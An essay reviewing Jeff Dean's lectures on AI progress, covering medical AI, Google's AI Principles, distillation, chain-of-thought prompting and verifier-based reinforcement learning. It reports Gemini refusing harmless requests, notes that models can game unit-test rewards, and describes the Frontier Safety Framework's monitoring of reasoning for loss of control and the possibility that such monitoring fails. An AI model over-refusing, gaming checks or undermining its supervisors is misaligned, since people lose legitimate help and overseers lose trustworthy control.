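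*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports Med-PaLM 2's results on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered 85.4% correctly when it generated several lines of reasoning and combined them into one answer. A variant trained only on MedQA reached 86.5%. In a separate comparison on 1,066 questions from the public, physicians preferred the model's written answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

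Customisation helped, but a general model could do just as well. The same paper lists a score of 86.1% for a base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Later in 2023, researchers at Microsoft got GPT-4 to 90.2% just by improving the prompts.

An exam question also supplies all the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas a patient may leave out an important symptom. Google began selling models based on Med-PaLM 2 to health companies in December 2023, under the name MedLM. The hospital chain HCA tried them for drafting emergency doctors' notes, which is useful but provides little evidence of how well they diagnose patients.

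In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested whether other models' medical knowledge helps the public. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of written cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them, partly because users gave the models incomplete information. High exam scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will help patients.

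Retinopathy screening has a much better record. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, but treatment can often prevent this if a doctor finds the damage early. In a 2016 *JAMA* paper that Dean's slides link to, Gulshan and colleagues took a network that had learned to recognise everyday objects and retrained it on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors. They then tested it on two separate collections of photographs, comparing its results with the majority verdict of a panel of ophthalmologists.

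The network outputs a score, so its users can decide how cautious to be. On the larger collection of 9,963 images, a setting that limits false alarms caught 90.3% of the cases needing referral and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others. A more cautious setting caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%.

Using the system in clinics was harder. Beede and colleagues interviewed nurses and watched them use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken for photographs, and slow internet connections held up the queue. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong, and some would have to take time off work. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of good photographs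 does not reflect these problems.

A larger Thai study, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health*, had better results. It covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and had about the same rate of false alarms. This strongly supports Dean's example because the data come from real patients in a national screening programme. But the study measured detection, and screening prevents blindness only if patients then get treatment.

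### The principles at the end of the lecture

Dean finished at Purdue with the AI Principles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had published them in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The text has two parts. The first sets seven aims for Google's AI:

1. It should benefit society.
2. It should not introduce unfair bias or make existing bias worse.
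3. Google should design and test it for safety.
4. It should answer to people.
5. Its design should protect privacy.
6. It should meet high scientific standards.
7. Google should offer it for uses consistent with the other aims.

The second part lists four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The four exclusions were still in force when Dean spoke, but Google dropped them when it revised the principles in February 2025.

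The exclusions were firmer than the aims, because outsiders can often tell whether a company is building a weapon but would struggle to prove that a product isn't "socially beneficial". The first exclusion still left room for judgment, since Google itself would weigh the benefits against the harms. Dean's February slides list the seven aims but omit the exclusions.

At Purdue, Dean described many of the areas covered by Google's AI Principles as unsolved research problems, and said that Google had published about 200 papers since 2018 on topics such as fairness, bias, privacy and safety. He was candid in telling students that the problems were still open. But the number of papers, about 35 a year, measures effort and doesn't show how well Google's products follow the principles. Treating the principles as research problems also suits their aims better than their exclusions, since management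 can decide whether to sell a surveillance system without any research breakthrough.

One member of the Purdue audience asked how anyone can be confident in the quality of the data when language models learn from public websites and then produce new text. The principles don't address this problem by name. The panel agreed that it was an open problem, and Dean stressed the need for techniques to tell machine-generated data from human data.

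By then Google had failed very publicly on the second principle. On 22 February, nine days after the Rice lecture, it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Users had posted historically absurd results, including images of Black and Asian people as German soldiers in 1943. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

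The tuning was meant to address a known problem: image generators often draw mostly white people when a request doesn't specify race. The crude fix created a new error, which supports Dean's view that bias is a hard problem. That doesn't excuse the release, because Google could have tested requests for historical soldiers before the launch without any new research, and the third principle already called for testing. Purdue University's report of the April lecture does not mention the episode. Google began to restore images of people in late August 2024, using a newer image model and at first only for paying users.

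## Zurich, Minnesota and Stanford, 2025: how the models were built and what could go wrong

In 2025 Dean organised his lectures as a history, going through the inventions behind Gemini roughly in order. He had arranged the earlier lectures by areas where machine learning was improving. In November he told his Stanford audience that he would cover about 15 years of developments, with one or two slides for each. Blockchain News' *Key AI Trends and Deep Learning Breakthroughs* gives the lecture's subtitle as "How Did We Get Here and What Can We Do Now?"

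His spring lecture at ETH Zurich followed nearly the same sequence, judging by the summary from AI Frontier Lectures. At Minnesota he described how algorithmic research and large computing systems together produced modern AI.

The new structure had less room for the old trends. At Stanford, Dean left out the phone features, mentioned science and health only in the conclusion, and gave responsibility a few closing sentences. This was partly because he ran short of time. About three-quarters of the way through, he said he was "way behind time", and he then skipped some slides.

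Dean began with the decades-old ideas of artificial neurons and backpropagation, and with his own undergraduate thesis. He then discussed DistBelief, the training software Google Brain built in 2012. It ran up to 200 copies of a network at once. Each copy fetched the current parameters, calculated a correction and sent it back, even though the other copies had changed the parameters in the meantime. Dean called this "completely mathematically wrong", but it worked, and Google could train networks 50 to 100 times larger than any before. The next big step was the Transformer in 2017. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and compressed everything they had read into a single list of numbers. A Transformer keeps the numbers for every word and uses a method called attention to learn which of them matter for the next prediction. Dean said this gave better accuracy with 10 to 100 times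 less computation.

At Rice, Dean had credited scale. In a May 2025 interview at a conference for startup founders, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he said that algorithmic improvements between generations of Gemini had been as important as the extra hardware, "or maybe even more so".

Dean presents the history of AI as seen from Google. At Stanford he acknowledged that some of the work came from elsewhere, and he praised PyTorch, a rival to Google's own software. But he didn't mention OpenAI's GPT models or ChatGPT, which strongly influenced the field's direction after 2020.

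### Distillation

Dean developed distillation with Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. He told the Sequoia audience that a leading conference had rejected their paper in 2014 as unlikely to have an impact.

The method changes what a model learns from each example. Dean's Stanford example was "perform the concerto for", with "violin" as the hidden next word. The usual error, −log p, depends only on the probability the model gave to "violin". It is the same whether the model's other guesses were sensible or absurd. In distillation, a model that has already been trained acts as a teacher and supplies its own probability q for every word. "Piano" and "trumpet" might get a fair share, and "airplane" almost nothing. The new model, the student, then tries to match the whole list:

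error = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + qₙ log pₙ)

The student now learns from every example that a piano is a more plausible answer than an airplane.

Dean's evidence was a speech experiment from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which a network with 85 million parameters had to identify the sound in each short slice of audio. Trained on all the data, it got 58.9% of the test slices right. With 3% of the data, about 20 million examples, accuracy fell to 44.5%, which Dean gave as 44%. The network scored 67.3% on those training examples, so it had largely memorised them. Trained on the same 3% with a teacher model's probabilities, it got 57.0% of the test slices right.

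share of the loss recovered = (57.0 − 44.5) / (58.9 − 44.5) = 12.5 / 14.4 ≈ 87%

The student trained on only 3% of the data, but its teacher had already trained on all of it, so the result doesn't show that 3% is enough to build a good speech recogniser. It shows how much information the teacher's probabilities carry. Dean used the experiment to support the claim that a small model can come close to a large one, but the student was the same size as the network it was compared with. Products such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model that Google distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, are better evidence for that claim.

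Dean expected that only a handful of developers would be able to afford to build the most capable models, and that many others would use lighter models distilled from them.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few solved problems with the working written out, and the model writes its own working before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

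Dean joked at Stanford about how excited everyone had been, three years earlier, to get 15% of such problems right. The paper reports several models' scores on GSM8K, the collection of school word problems he was talking about:

| Model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google, 137 billion parameters) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 175 billion) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google, 540 billion) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
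| Codex (OpenAI) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

His 15% is close to the result for LaMDA, the weakest of these four. The paper's headline result was PaLM's 56.9%, which beat the previous record of 55%. Dean's figure therefore understates what models could do in 2022 by a factor of about four and makes the later progress look bigger than it was.

Dean offered two reasons why writing out the steps helps: the model does more computation before it answers, and it can work through the problem in stages. Wei and colleagues tested the first by having LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer. It scored 6.4%, no better than without the dots. It scored 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer, so that didn't help either. This is decent evidence that the content of the steps matters. It isn't conclusive, because the row of dots was only as long as the equation for the problem, and nobody had trained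 the model to use dots.

The technique also depended on the model's size. A version of LaMDA with 8 billion parameters did worse when it wrote out its steps than when it didn't, because small models produced fluent but illogical reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Once a model writes out its solution, a computer can sometimes mark it. Dean described three sources of reward for reinforcement learning: people who rate the answers, a second model that judges them, and automatic checks in mathematics and programming. He thought the automatic checks were probably among the most important. The procedure is roughly this:

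1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem.
2. A program scores each one. For a mathematical proof, a proof checker tests every step against the rules of logic and can report that, say, step 73 is wrong. For computer code, the model gets some reward if the code compiles, and more if it passes unit tests, which run the code on known cases and check the results.
3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring solutions more likely.

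In a common version, the adjustment depends on how far each score lies above or below the group's average. Suppose two of eight solutions pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so training reinforces the two passing solutions with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the others with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

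The model learns whatever the checker rewards. Unit tests cover only some cases, so a model can earn the full reward with code that fails on others. A proof checker is much stricter. But most of what people ask of AI, such as advice for a patient, has no such checker. Dean called reinforcement learning in areas without checkable answers an important open problem, according to Stellar Moments' *Jeff Dean* (2026), an apparently machine-written summary of his Princeton lecture.

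Dean also mentioned that developers use reinforcement learning to make models polite and to keep them off certain topics for safety. This was the lecture's only reference to safety apart from the ending.

He then showed how much the models had improved at mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students over two days. In July 2025 a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. It solved problem 3, which Dean described as one of the two hardest, but failed on problem 6. Google's 2024 entry had used specialised systems and solved four.

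The Olympiad is a better test than GSM8K because its problems are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Olympiad problems are also the kind of task that suits this training best.

### "Done well"

At the end of his Stanford lecture, Dean said he expected AI to have a dramatic effect on health care, education, scientific research, media creation and misinformation. He was most enthusiastic about AI's potential to make deep expertise available to many more people. People who have never learned to program can now get a computer to build them a website, and he thought AI could open up other fields in the same way. "Done well I think our AI assisted future is bright," he said, but he added that he was "not completely oblivious" and that misinformation, the only danger he named, was a potential concern.

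To explain the condition "done well", Dean referred the students to a paper he had written the year before with John Hennessy, David Patterson and others. He didn't give the title, but his description fits *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). He had probably drawn on it at Minnesota too. The University of Minnesota reports him saying that researchers, practitioners, policymakers and others can together "maximize the upsides of AI and minimize its downsides", which almost exactly matches a sentence in the paper. In his commencement address on the same visit, he told graduates that "not all uses of technology are beneficial".

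The paper has nine authors from universities, startups, Google and a policy institute. They interviewed two dozen experts, including Barack Obama on governance, the chemistry Nobel laureate John Jumper on science and the novelist Neal Stephenson on entertainment. Interviews like these are a good way to collect ideas, but they can't establish which ones work. From them the team drew five guidelines:

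- People and AI working together can do more than either alone.
- AI should raise productivity in fields where cheaper services create more demand, and so more jobs.
- It should remove drudgery first.
- Its effects differ between rich and poor countries.
- High-stakes uses need rigorous evaluation, such as randomised trials, and monitoring after release.

The paper then proposes 18 milestones, including a tutor for every child in their own language, an aide that takes over health workers' paperwork, and AI audits with clear procedures. Cuéllar and colleagues want a prize of at least $1 million for each milestone, and research centres lasting three to five years where a field needs more groundwork. They want people who got rich in computing to provide the money. Their evidence for prizes is a list of 18 earlier prizes, 12 of which had been won in full, typically after three years. That is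 encouraging, but they chose the examples themselves, and the list doesn't show whether the same work would have happened without a prize.

The paper distinguishes misinformation, which it describes as false information that AI produces by accident, from disinformation, which people spread on purpose. To counter disinformation, it proposes a "Disinformation Detective Agency", under which international organisations would hold the best tools for detecting fakes and answer requests from the police and election watchdogs, much as anti-doping bodies test athletes. Access would be restricted because forgers could otherwise use the tools to keep revising an image until it passed.

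The difficulty is accuracy. The paper cites an OpenAI tool that recognised 98% of images made by the company's own generator and wrongly flagged 0.5% of images that weren't made by AI. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images come from that generator and the rest are genuine. The tool would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 50, so about a third of the flagged images would be genuine. It also did worse on images from other companies' generators. An agency would need a good detector for each generator, and the makers of freely downloadable models may be unable to supply one.

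Dean's summary at Stanford was much narrower than the paper. Cuéllar and colleagues also discuss biased decisions, cyberattacks, help with designing weapons, and large numbers of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) behaving in unexpected ways. They set aside artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) and note only that progress towards it may speed up both the benefits and the risks.

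### What Google published in 2025

Google was more specific about severe risks in writing than Dean was on stage, but it withdrew some of its promises. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the AI Principles that Dean had ended his Purdue lecture with. The new version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It drops the four exclusions, including the one on weapons. Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says that the likely benefits should substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which outsiders will find much harder to check than a ban on weapons.

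On the same day, Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Google tests its models for early signs that they are approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger protection against its theft and for safeguards before release. Several levels concern misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A third version, in September 2025, added a level for manipulation powerful enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

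The framework also covers loss of control, in which a model undermines the people supervising it. Google's initial safeguard is to have software check the model's written reasoning for signs of this. The safeguard builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which Dean presented as a way to get better answers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that the written steps give insight into a model's behaviour, but cautioned that how fully they explain an answer was an open question. The framework acknowledges that monitoring may stop working as models improve and leaves its replacement to further research. The framework is voluntary, and Google itself decides when a model has reached one of its levels.

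Misinformation was at least a serious danger, whether or not it was the right one to single out. The 2024 paper cites a hopeful example of AI's power to persuade, a study in which conversations with AI often talked people out of conspiracy theories. Such a system could presumably also persuade people to believe them.

The bigger problem with Dean's ending is that it covered only what AI tells people, leaving out risks from what it does, such as the cyberattacks and loss of control included in Google's own framework.

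Dean gave the lecture again at Princeton in February 2026. The abstract, Princeton University's *Important Trends in AI* (2026), adds two topics, how Google organises a project as large as Gemini and which areas will advance quickly. It does not mention safety or misuse, but as at Purdue, the abstract is weak evidence of what he said in the lecture.

### The junior engineer

Dean made his most testable prediction outside the lectures, at the Sequoia conference in May 2025. Someone asked how far the field was from an AI that could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. Dean replied, "Not that far", then said it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". He said that besides writing code, the AI would need to run tests, track down performance problems and use the same tools as human engineers. He thought it could learn much of this by reading documentation and trying things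 out.

Dean judged the forecast himself in July 2026, at an event for startup founders run by the investment firm Y Combinator. 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean：AI竞争正从模型规模转向系统组织智能* (2026) identifies the interviewer as Diana Hu. The interviewer misremembered the forecast as a claim that AI had already reached that level in 2025. In 张's Chinese transcript, *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场*, Dean answered that it depended on the definition of "junior engineer" but that the prediction was basically right. He said models had improved at complex tasks faster than he expected, and agents could now work on some problems for days or weeks.

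His own example supports him. He and his colleague Sanjay had taught agents to speed up low-level software by repeatedly measuring its performance and changing the code, which is the sort of work he had said a virtual engineer would need to do. The same interview covered agents' tendency to go off course after 30 or 40 steps. Dean's remedies were to give them written instructions that keep them on familiar paths, and to have several agents try different approaches while another picks the best. The forecast was a good one, but he never said what would count as a failure, which left him plenty of room to judge it generously.

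If he is right, there is less reason to hope, as he did in his paper with Cuéllar and colleagues, that some jobs will grow in number as workers become more productive. They gave programming as an example, since the United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970. Those productivity gains came from tools that programmers used, whereas an AI that does a junior engineer's work could reduce the number of entry-level jobs, even if demand for software keeps growing.

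When asked for a new prediction for 2027, Dean said that machine-learning systems would increasingly improve themselves by splitting a problem into parts, running many experiments on each and combining the results. He expected the same method to work in any field of science or engineering with a measurable goal. Within weeks he left Google to start a company based on that idea.
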